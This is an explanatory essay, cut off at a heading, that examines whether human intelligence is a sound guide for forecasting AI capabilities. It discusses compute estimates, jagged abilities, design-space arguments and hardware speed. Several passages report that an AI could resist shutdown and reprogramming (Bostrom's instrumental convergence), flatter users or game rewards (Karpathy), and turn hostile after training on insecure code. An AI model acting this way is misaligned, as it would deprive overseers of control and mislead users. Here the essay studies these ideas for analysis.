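# Can human intelligence be used to forecast AI capabilities, given how differently AI is built?

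## What forecasters infer from human intelligence, and how AI differs from a brain

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from the human mind because it is the only known intelligence that can work on almost any subject. They use it to estimate how much computing power intelligence requires, to judge which tasks are hard, and to interpret good exam results. Critics object that these comparisons mislead because AI systems run on a different substrate (the physical stuff a mind or program runs on, such as neurons or silicon chips), learn by different methods, and develop under different pressures.

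In the autumn of 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the best models still did worse than people on simple visual tests. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof of this 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers on 20 November. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after several computer programs had checked all 17 million lines. In September, the best AI model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 66.7% of the faces right, against 90.7% for people (Illingworth 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues 2026) used 522 questions about pictures and video clips that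 any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People scored 93.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and the best version of Claude on the test scored 44.6%.

No human has this profile. Anyone who could settle the Riemann hypothesis could also tell the time and see whether a car will fit a gap. Researchers call a system's capabilities jagged when it excels at some tasks but fails at others that people find similar or easier. This jaggedness is the clearest reason to doubt AI forecasts based on human intelligence.

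### Five inferences from people to machines

Forecasters make at least five separate inferences about AI by comparing it with human intelligence, and each relies on its own assumption.

One inference is that AI will match the brain in the year when as much computing as the brain does becomes affordable. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that measures trends in the field, gives a typical estimate in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Based on the number of connections in the brain and how often they fire, Erdil estimates that it performs 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A person lives through roughly a billion seconds by the age of 30, so growing up takes the equivalent of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. Turning that figure into a date requires assuming that a machine learns about as much from each operation as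 a brain does. Erdil thinks machines learn less, because the leading systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation as a brain, and far more data, and would have been superhuman if their algorithms had been as good.

Forecasters also infer the order in which tasks will be automated from how hard people find them. For example, they expect machines to drive before they do research mathematics, because almost any teenager can learn to drive and hardly anyone can do research mathematics. The history of computing is evidence against this inference. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. This pattern, in which what people find hard is often easy for machines and vice versa, is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*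 (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) attributes the mistake to confusing a task's difficulty, meaning how badly people do at it, with its complexity, meaning how many elementary calculations it takes. Recognising a friend in a photograph takes vastly more calculations than multiplying two six-digit numbers. The distinction is sound, but the paper still made a poor forecast. It predicted that interpreting human language would stay difficult for AI in the near future, and ChatGPT appeared the following year.

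Forecasters also infer ability from test results. A person who passes a medical exam can probably treat patients, because studying for the exam usually also teaches much that it doesn't test. A model may pass without having learned those other things. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its representatives spoke of the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason as people do. The results behind the launch included ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also cautioned that mastering closed puzzles with fixed rules does not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Two months later, Hong (2026),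 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its index of test results.

Erdil suspects that the human range, the span from a beginner to the best expert, is a bad scale for forecasting the pace of AI progress. Forecasters who use it may reason that because a grandmaster is far better than a club player, a program that plays at club level must need decades more work. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the median, so they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than muscle control, when the true order is the reverse. On his account, people differ little in seeing and moving because natural selection acted on those skills for so long, while mathematical talent varies enormously because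 selection barely acted on it. He therefore expects tasks with a wide human spread to be automated early, provided the people compared have had equal training. He adds that this does not always work and offers it as one signal among many.

The last of the five inferences is that a capable AI will resist being switched off, because people who gain power tend to cling to it. In *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, says he thinks such reasoning is wrong about where these motives come from. He attributes fear, anger and the hunger for status to optimization pressure, meaning whatever selects or trains a system toward some results. Animals were selected for surviving and reproducing in a dangerous world, while today's AI models are trained to imitate human text, then rewarded for solving set tasks, then selected in commercial trials that favour whichever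 version brings users back. From this he predicts that AI models will flatter users and tend to guess at what a task rewards. This is a reason to stop assuming that AI has animal drives, but not a reason to assume that it lacks them. Human text is full of people who want to stay alive, and a system built to imitate that text could reproduce the behaviour without having evolved.

Any one of these inferences can fail while the others hold. A forecast date based on the brain's computing power could be right even if every guess about which job AI takes over first were wrong, and a misleading exam score has no bearing on whether an AI would resist shutdown. Writers on the subject therefore accept some of these inferences and reject others. Erdil reasons from the brain's computing power but rejects the everyday assumption that what is hard for people is hard for AI. Korteling and colleagues warn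 that it may be very misleading to use our own mind as a model for AI, yet in the same paper they use an argument about human evolution to explain why perception is harder to build than arithmetic.

### How a neural network learns

Most of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions made of simple units loosely based on nerve cells. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to other units. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, which hold everything the network has learned.

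Training is the process that sets them. Agoston (2024), in *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain*, describes a common version for text. The weights start out random. The network receives passages in which some words are hidden, puts forward a word for each gap, and has its weights adjusted until its output agrees with the right answers. The usual method of adjustment is gradient descent. A formula measures how wrong the output was, calculus then gives the slope of that error with respect to each weight, and the computer moves every weight a little way downhill:

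new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Training repeats this over billions of words, and the network becomes good at filling gaps. Nobody programs in rules of grammar or facts about France. The weights come to encode whatever helps lower the error, in a form that people find hard to read.

A large language model is a big network that learns from text this way, now usually by predicting the next word instead of a hidden one. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are built on such models. Developers then add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers need a way to score attempts, but they don't need an example answer for the model to copy. This works much better for mathematics, where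 a computer can check the result, than for a question like why the man in the video stopped running after the bus.

### Brain and machine side by side

| | Human brain | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Units and connections | About 86 billion neurons, roughly 100 trillion connections | Artificial units; 175 billion parameters in GPT-3 (2020), more in many later models |
| Signal speed | At most 120 metres per second | Close to the speed of light |
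| Power use | About 20 watts | About 700 watts for one AI chip, over 20 million for the largest supercomputer |
| Memory | Perhaps 100 terabytes; knowledge fades without use | One or two bytes per parameter; stays exact |
| Copying | A learned skill stays in one brain | A learned skill copies to any similar machine |
| Language data | About 5 million words a year for a child | Billions to trillions of words in training |
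| Learning rule | Unknown | Gradient descent |

Several of these figures are less certain than they look. *Emerging memristive neurons for neuromorphic computing and sensing* counts 86 billion neurons with up to 10,000 connections each, which would make 860 trillion connections if every neuron reached the maximum. Erdil's figure of 100 trillion implies a little over a thousand per neuron. It is also unclear whether a connection in the brain and a parameter in a network are the same sort of thing. *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* presents the dispute as a conversation in which one side rates a single neuron above an entire artificial network. The other side agrees that neurons are complex but replies that a multilayer network can stand in for one and run 2,000 times faster than a detailed biological simulation. If it takes a small network to imitate one neuron,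 comparing the number of units in brains and artificial networks is of little use for forecasting.

The brain's advantage in energy efficiency depends heavily on which machine it is compared with. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* puts the brain's power use at 20 watts, over a million times less than the largest supercomputer's, and Korteling and colleagues likewise call brains millions of times more efficient than computers. Erdil, however, finds that the brain has about the same raw processing power as one H100, an Nvidia AI chip rated at up to 700 watts. That would make the brain about 35 times more efficient, subject to a hundredfold uncertainty in how much it computes.

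Nerve signals are slow, as Korteling and colleagues point out, and the brain compensates by running an enormous number of connections at once. Speed and power affect what a machine costs to run and how soon it answers. AI also differs from a brain in that a trained network can be copied. A surgeon's skill is lost when the surgeon dies, and genes cannot pass it on because the genome holds far less information than the brain. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes and the brain at 100 terabytes, if each connection stores one byte. Parents pass on a plan for a brain that can learn, and every child has to start learning from the beginning. Once a network has learned a skill, its owner can run a million copies, so human careers offer no guide to how quickly that skill will spread.

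Korteling and colleagues conclude from their list of contrasts, which includes speed, energy and copying, that human and artificial intelligence must have different qualities. That conclusion goes further than the list supports. As they say, software is independent of hardware in a digital machine, so the same program gives the same answers on an inefficient computer as on an efficient one. Differences in energy use or signal speed therefore need not produce differences in thinking. The case for different minds has to rest on the bottom two rows of the table, data and learning.

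Language models train on far more words than children hear. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* equates about five million words with up to a year of what a child hears. At that rate, a ten-year-old has heard some 50 million words, and a model trained on a trillion has had 20,000 times as many. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* calls the asymmetry striking and asks whether machines that need billions of words can explain how children manage with millions. But children also see, touch and get answers back, which word counts leave out. The gap may also partly reflect what developers want from their models. According to the *Pipeline* paper, the best language models come close to human competence in grammar on roughly as many words as people hear, so the trillions may serve largely to teach facts and skills beyond grammar.

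The table lists the brain's learning rule as "unknown", and Karpathy writes three question marks for it. Neuroscientists can name mechanisms, such as connections that strengthen with use, but they have no agreed account of how these let people learn algebra or a language. A forecaster can measure how much computing a brain does and still not know how much learning results.

### Differences among AI systems

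The right-hand column of that table mostly describes language models, but some AI systems have little in common with them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, contained no neural network. Its engineers, with help from grandmasters, wrote rules for what makes a position good, largely by hand, and the machine searched about 200 million positions a second for the line of play that scored best. In a person, chess skill at that level comes with memory, patience and the ability to learn other games, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

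AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, reached a higher standard of chess with a different method. It started with the rules, random weights and no human games, and improved through reinforcement learning by playing millions of games against itself. Its network learned to identify promising moves, so it examined only tens of thousands of positions a second. The same method also produced champion-level programs for Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, though DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game.

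A language model is trained in the opposite order, on human writing first and with reward afterwards. Karpathy regards the imitation of text as the foundation and everything later as an addition to it. The model is also only part of the system, and its score can depend on the software around it. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software, which carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. We wouldn't expect a person's test score to depend on such an arrangement, although a person who lost their train of thought after every move might also do worse.

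"AI" therefore covers more than one kind of mind, and an inference that makes sense for one system can be meaningless for another. The comparison with a child's word count does not apply to AlphaZero, which did not learn from text. Flattery was not a risk with Deep Blue, because it played against an opponent and had no users to please. Language models are harder to place because they learn from a record of human thought. Karpathy, who wants readers to stop picturing them as animals, concedes that this human material makes the distinction less clear.

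## The view that human minds are too narrow a sample

If Deep Blue, AlphaZero and a language model have so little in common with one another, studying people may reveal little about any of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has warned about the technology's dangers since the early 2000s, gave this objection its best-known form in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), an essay now on the site Read the Sequences. The idea of a space of possible minds is older. Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, credits the philosopher Aaron Sloman with first taking up the problem of describing it, in 1984. Every conceivable mind is a point in this space, and similar minds lie close together. Yudkowsky's argument then runs roughly like this:

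1. All humans share one brain design, so human minds fill only a tiny dot in the space.
2. The word "AI" covers every other design that engineers might build, and those designs vary far more than people do.
3. Facts about a small, uniform group do not carry over to a much larger and more varied one.
4. Knowledge of human minds therefore does not tell us what AIs, as a class, will do.

Humans are alike because of how they reproduce. A child's brain grows from a mixture of two people's genes, which would hardly work if each parent's genes specified a different brain design. Evolution also preserves parts that other parts depend on. ATP synthase, which supplies cells with energy, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Two AI programs need not share any such inheritance, so Yudkowsky suggests that they could be less alike than a person and a petunia. He compares the word "AI"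 to a word for everything that isn't a duck, since it groups together things that may have little in common.

Yudkowsky also gives a counting argument, limited to minds whose complete description fits into a trillion bits, about as much as a phone can store. There are roughly 2^1,000,000,000,000 such descriptions. A claim that all these minds do a certain thing has that many chances to be false, because one exception disproves it, and a claim that at least one of them does it has just as many chances to be true. He advises against saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

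He thinks people ignore this advice because they normally predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works well among humans, but it leads people to expect a human response from any kind of mind. He would rather ask what a particular mind's makeup causes it to do.

### Predicting motives without human psychology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, applied the same picture to motives in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Hannah Arendt, the political theorist, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains would look nearly identical even under a microscope. An intelligent alien would at least have evolved, so we could guess that it cared about food, injury or its offspring, but we have no such grounds for guessing what a machine would care about. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final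 goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so there is no contradiction in a highly intelligent machine having only that goal.

Such a machine could still be predictable. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal, and if they copy it from a human brain, it may keep that person's motives. Bostrom also suggests working out what almost any goal requires, which we can do without knowing the machine's particular goal or motives. A machine that has to count sand next year is more likely to finish if it is still running then and nobody has changed its goal. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and reprogramming, even if it has no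 fear of death. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the way a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

Bostrom thus reaches much the same prediction as someone who reasons that a powerful AI will try to keep power because people do, but he doesn't rely on human psychology. The two methods sometimes give different predictions. People usually value their own survival for itself, whereas software that can copy itself exactly has little reason to protect any one copy. He therefore expects the goal's survival to matter more than the machine's.

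However, his method is of little use for forecasting capabilities. It starts from a system that already plans well, and it doesn't indicate when such a system will exist or whether it will learn to drive before it learns surgery. It also doesn't support a gloomy picture of AI in general. Shanahan argues that the benevolent and psychopathic AIs of popular fiction are both human stereotypes, with values taken from modern Western society.

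### Humans as specialists

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argue from how varied minds could be, while a related argument starts from how odd human intelligence is. Korteling and colleagues compare AI researchers to people who reason about unfamiliar organisms by analogy with humans. They judge this kind of reasoning about AI "probably unwarranted" because AI's substrate and architecture differ so much from those of human intelligence. They would define intelligence as the capacity to realize complex goals, which doesn't mention people.

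Proponents of this view also doubt that forecasters should treat human reasoning as the normal form of intelligence, because they see it as a late and rather makeshift example. The machinery for sensing, moving and staying alive evolved over more than a billion years, but the abilities people are proudest of, such as logic and calculation, are probably less than 100,000 years old and had to be built from those older parts. Conscious working memory handles perhaps 10 to 50 bits a second, and psychologists have described more than 200 systematic biases in human judgement.

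Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021) and denies that humans are general intelligences. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so humans are not general if a machine can learn even one task that no human can. He lists several such tasks that software had already managed, including recovering passwords from the sound of typing and telling a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the back of the eye.

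He also borrows a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A learning program that didn't rely on this would lose nothing from the scrambling. Nobody has run this experiment, and brains are fairly adaptable (in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading Braille). But it illustrates how an ability that feels general can depend on a particular arrangement of the input.

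The eye photographs are the more useful example for a forecaster. Doctors did not know the information was there, so no ranking of tasks by human difficulty would have included this one. Human performance gives some evidence, good or bad, about when machines will do the things people do, but none about abilities people lack.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, makes the same case with chess. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, often called the best player in history, is good only by comparison with other people, because a program on an ordinary computer can now beat him easily. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already objected to this line of thought in December 2025. According to The Decoder, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted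 that any finite system has to specialize somewhat, but he argued that brains and large AI models both approximate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation, so in theory they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a small fraction of the possible problems. Their side of the argument is better for forecasting, because forecasters need to know what a system will learn in a given number of years with a given amount of computing. But the same reply applies to AI, which also runs on finite hardware, and they conclude that developers should aim for systems that specialize quickly instead of systems that do everything.

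Yampolskiy draws a far more alarming conclusion from the same premise. He defines AGI as the ability to learn anything learnable, which makes it identical to superintelligence, and infers that the step from human level to far beyond it must be sudden. But this definition doesn't determine how fast AI will progress. The first system to master every learnable task would be superintelligent even if engineers had spent fifty years building up to it, one ability at a time. He also suggests that if someone had combined the AI programs of 2020 into one agent, it would have beaten any individual person on average across all possible problems. That may be true, but most possible problems don't matter to anyone, and forecasters want to know how well AI will perform on the few that do.

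### Which difference matters most

Karpathy ranks optimization pressure as the most important difference between machines and brains because, in his view, it determines where a system ends up if training continues for long enough. He places it above differences in the substrate, the learning algorithm and the way the finished system operates. In operation, an animal has a body and never stops learning, while a language model starts each session from the same fixed weights.

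Karpathy uses this ranking to explain jagged capability. An animal can die if it fails at any one of many tasks, such as finding food, avoiding predators or reading its rivals' intentions, so natural selection favours all-round competence. A language model faces no such penalty for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and its developers may not even notice the failure unless it loses them users or lowers a score they care about. Karpathy therefore expects a model's abilities to follow the tasks in its training data and rewards, with gaps elsewhere.

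Karpathy's claim is more useful to a forecaster than a warning against generalizing, because it can be tested. If he is right, what a company trains and rewards should predict a model's next strengths better than what people find easy does, and a weakness should shrink once developers start rewarding the missing skill.

Karpathy's ranking of the objective above the algorithm and hardware is less secure. Deep Blue and AlphaZero were both built to win at chess, but only AlphaZero's method carried over to Go and shogi. Since the objective was the same, the algorithm made that difference. Karpathy's claim is about the limit of long training, and nobody knows how close today's systems are to that limit. Over the few years that most forecasts cover, the algorithm and hardware may matter just as much as the objective.

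### Developers do not build minds at random

Yudkowsky's counting argument establishes that possible minds are enormously varied. A forecaster usually has a narrower question, such as what the next few systems will be able to do, and the size of the space does not answer it. The chance that the next AI has some trait X is

P(X) = the sum, over all designs that have X, of the chance that developers build that design.

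Strange designs for minds don't affect a forecast of AI capabilities, however many are possible, if nobody is going to build them. Similarly, we can safely predict that most of next year's novels will be about people, even though nearly all possible strings of 100,000 words are gibberish.

Developers choose from a small region of the space of possible minds. They mostly start from designs that already work, train them on human writing and reward them for doing tasks that people value. Nature may also narrow the choice. Yampolskiy himself cites work by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that neural networks succeed because data from the natural world has simple regularities, such as symmetry and the tendency of nearby things to affect each other most. Networks would do worse on randomly generated problems. Brains evolved among the same regularities, so brains and neural networks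 may be good at some of the same things for the same reason.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, proposes that a language model first learns to simulate the many characters in its human-written training text, because it cannot predict what a person will write without some model of that person's beliefs and aims. Further training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant. To predict how new training will change the assistant, the paper advises asking what sort of person would behave the way the training rewards.

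Marks and colleagues' best example is a surprising result from 2025, in which a model trained to write code with hidden security holes began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. The broader hostility did not appear when researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code. Both results make sense if we think of a person, since a programmer who secretly sabotages a client's work is probably malicious, while one who writes faulty code on request is just doing the job. The design-space argument gives no reason to expect either result. But Marks and colleagues were mostly explaining results that other researchers had already published, which is easier than predicting them.

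They also describe where the theory might fail. When a model makes a mistake that no educated person would, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, they attribute it to the model's limited skill at playing its part. They therefore expect human-like intentions from an assistant without expecting human-like competence. This is an important limit for forecasting capabilities, because even if the theory is correct, it supports reasoning from people about what an assistant will try to do much more than about what it will do well.

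Marks and colleagues think the human influence could also weaken if developers do much more training after the imitation stage, or train models to handle things unlike anything in human experience, such as readings from industrial sensors. There is already some sign of this. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained only to imitate text predict human behaviour better with each generation, but that later training makes them worse at it, and that this effect is growing.

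### Imitating people without working like them

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the point about human text in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She has to know each one as an individual, including how he will react to a spilled beer or a joke. She does not get drunk in the process, and if she did, her predictions would get worse because she would start to mix up her subjects. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a network to predict angry people likewise should not make it angry, and that what it needs to predict millions of different people is unlike what it needs to be one of them.

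People often predict another person's anger by feeling a little of it themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this shortcut works only because both people have the same kind of brain. A network starts from random weights, with no human brain to use as a template, so it has to find another way to predict anger.

The actress analogy works better for moods than for skills. Being drunk makes prediction harder, but knowing arithmetic makes it easier. As Marks and colleagues point out, a model that has to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 will do best if it can multiply. A model that predicts good mathematicians well must have some way of getting mathematics right, even if it differs from theirs. The difference may not matter to a forecaster on familiar problems, but on unfamiliar ones the two methods can give different answers, and then success at imitation is a poor guide to what the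 model will do. The analogy can't show how similar the methods are, so that has to be tested by experiment.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make this complaint about the whole book, which they say relies on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers should expect evidence. The complaint is fair when applied to the actress analogy, but the opposite assumption, that a system which writes like a person must work like one, also needs evidence.

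### Why the argument favours no date

A forecaster who accepts that AI is unlike the human mind may overestimate how long AI will take to match it, as Garry Kasparov did in 1989. An interviewer reminded him that computers had recently beaten two grandmasters and asked if one would ever be world champion. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous because a machine would lack intuition and imagination. In 1996 he played an early version of Deep Blue, which offered a pawn in a way he had thought no computer could. He won that match and thought he had a few years left because the machine's intelligence was of a weird and inflexible kind, but he lost the rematch the next year.

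In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say Kasparov was right that Deep Blue had no intuitive sense of a good position. But it found the same moves by searching, and it needed his intuition no more than a robot arm needs blood. They think the belief that a machine must be human-like because it works has the same source as the belief that it can't work because it isn't human-like, and that both are errors.

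Korteling and colleagues came close to the second error. They argued that digital and biological minds have different qualities, and predicted that AI systems would probably remain unconscious machines or special-purpose devices for the foreseeable future. But differences in hardware or architecture did not imply that machines would stay narrow. Leaving consciousness aside, the prediction about special-purpose devices proved wrong. Five years later, a single model such as Claude could write poems, debug software and explain why people crave sugar.

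Other writers who stress the gap between human and machine minds disagree widely about the future. Yampolskiy expects a sudden leap beyond human ability. In remarks from October 2025 quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy was reluctant to take inspiration from brains because they came from such a different process. He thought it would take about a decade to fix what AI agents lacked, including the ability to keep learning. LeCun told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). These writers share a premise, so it cannot explain why their forecasts differ. Karpathy based his estimate on specific things that agents could not yet do, which would be just as relevant if AI worked exactly like a brain.

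The argument widens the range of a forecast but doesn't move its centre. Suppose a forecaster estimates from the human brain that a skill requires an amount of computation C, and that the computation developers can afford grows tenfold every k years. If a machine built differently might need anywhere from a hundredth of C to a hundred times C, the skill could arrive up to 2k years earlier or later than forecast. Yudkowsky has used the differences in design to criticise dates based on the brain's computing power, but the differences alone don't show whether those dates are too early or too late. To justify an earlier or later central date, a forecaster needs evidence about the machines, such as how much they learn from each operation.

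## The view that the human level has no special place on a machine's scale

Some forecasters treat the hardware differences between brains and computers as evidence in themselves. Human ability stops where it does partly because skulls are small, bodies have little energy to spare, nerve signals are slow and people die. Computers have limits too, but there is no reason for those limits to fall in the same place. On this view, AI progress should not slow as it nears the human level, and a system that reaches that level should soon pass it.

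Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* lists the biological limits in more detail. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which restricts brain volume, and brain tissue uses so much energy that a body can support only a limited number of brain cells. Larger brains also spend a growing share of their volume on wiring. These limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. Returns to intelligence probably fall off sharply at some point, but Sotala sees no reason why that point should coincide with the level human biology allows.

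Sotala also cites a fifty-year American study of gifted young people. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 32% of the highest quarter earned a doctorate, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter, and the highest quarter were about seven times as likely to get tenure at a leading university. More ability evidently still helps near the top of the human range. However, doctorates and tenured posts go to whoever outranks the competition, so a small advantage in ability can produce a large difference in career success. The study also can't show how far the gains continue beyond the ability of the most capable people.

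### Larger, longer-lived and copied

A company can give an AI system more chips and memory whenever it can pay for them, and Sotala thinks this could allow much richer mental models of a situation. The psychologist Gary Klein found that when people imagine how events will unfold, they usually consider about three causes and six steps, whereas computer simulations can handle tens of thousands of variables. But more memory chips would widen a mind's working memory only if its algorithm could use them. Part of the human limit may come from how well the brain separates relevant information from irrelevant, which is a matter of software.

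The comparison with chimpanzees also suggests that a bigger brain was not enough to turn an ape into a human, because evolution could otherwise have done it much faster. But the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so large gains in ability do not always need enormous increases in hardware.

Today's AI benefits less from a long life than one might expect. People take about twenty years to reach the start of a research career and have perhaps forty more to use what they know, while a trained network doesn't age. But a language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it would learn nothing from another century of operation unless its developers kept training it.

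Copying multiplies the amount of work a system can do without making any single copy more able. How much that helps depends on the problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one of 500 copies would succeed more than 99% of the time. This only works if someone can recognise a right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy for a computer-checked proof and hard for a business plan. The attempts must also fail for different reasons, but copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses, so adding copies wouldn't help if the model can't read a clock face.

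Sotala cites evidence that parallel work helps people with less clearly defined problems. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, volunteers predicted political events and were scored on a scale where lower is better and guessing earns 0.5. Teams beat individuals with similar training by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year, when ordinary participants averaged 0.37. Team members each had to read much of the same material and could share what they learned only as fast as they could write. Copies of an AI might avoid some of that duplication, but the tournament results don't show how much they would gain.

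### Clock speed and speed of thought

Erdil explains in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) why it is a mistake to compare the speed of AI and human thought by dividing a chip's clock speed by the firing rate of connections in the brain. The clock in a leading AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, and connections in the brain typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, so this calculation suggests that AI thinks at least ten million times faster than people.

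A single tick is too short for the chip to do anything useful. On an A100, an Nvidia AI chip, it takes about 30 ticks to fetch a number from the nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. Neural networks run mostly on matrix multiplications, in which the chip multiplies and adds whole tables of numbers. Even the smallest of these takes 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large language model has around 100 layers of units, each layer needs at least two multiplications, and no layer can start until the one before has finished:

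100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

The model needs at least 20 milliseconds to produce one token, a word or part of a word. It must finish each token before it can begin the next, so it writes at most 50 a second, not far from the speed at which people read. The chip can serve many other users in the same 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't speed up any single chain of reasoning.

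Erdil estimates that such a model still writes about twenty times faster than a person types. Computers multiply whole numbers more than ten billion times faster than people do. The speed advantage therefore depends on the task, and it tends to shrink as the task gets more complicated. He recommends comparing total computation instead.

The limit of 50 tokens applies to the hardware of early 2024, and engineers can raise it. Someone who replied to the essay calculated that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in its network could run about a million times faster than a brain, though it would need over 300,000 times as much silicon. Erdil answered that a single chip with 10^15 such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and that light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. Chips designed for low latency have since generated more than a thousand tokens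 a second with mid-sized models. Newer models lose some of that gain because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Waiting for the world

Thinking faster speeds up a project only to the extent that slow thinking was delaying it. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Somebody has to do experiments, and cells grow at their own pace. A simulation can run faster than a cell only by leaving something out, so somebody has to check it against real cells.

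A simple formula shows how much this matters. If experiments take up a fraction f of a project, and thinking becomes s times faster, then the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them spent on trials. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut the total to just over six years. But this calculation assumes that the researchers still run the same trials, and better thinking might let them skip the ones that would have failed.

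Sotala reaches a more optimistic conclusion from research on human experts. Practice makes people better only if they find out how they did. The psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters, who get quick, clear feedback. He found little among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts, who may never learn whether they were right. A machine that had to learn these jobs from the same poor feedback would face the same difficulty.

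But feedback can come from records as well as live experience. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess the grandmaster's next move, look it up, and work out what they missed. This is tiring for people, but an AI could do it all day with every record it had. Sotala expected that AI could learn mathematics and software security largely without new contact with the outside world, and much about social behaviour from what people post online. Physics would probably still need new experiments. Some things may remain unpredictable for any mind, because small measurement errors grow with time, as they do in weather forecasts.

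Together, Kelly's and Sotala's arguments suggest that AI will pass people at very different times in different fields. It should pass them early in fields where feedback is fast, reliable and easy to get, and late in fields that depend on slow experiments, even if people find both kinds of field equally hard.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

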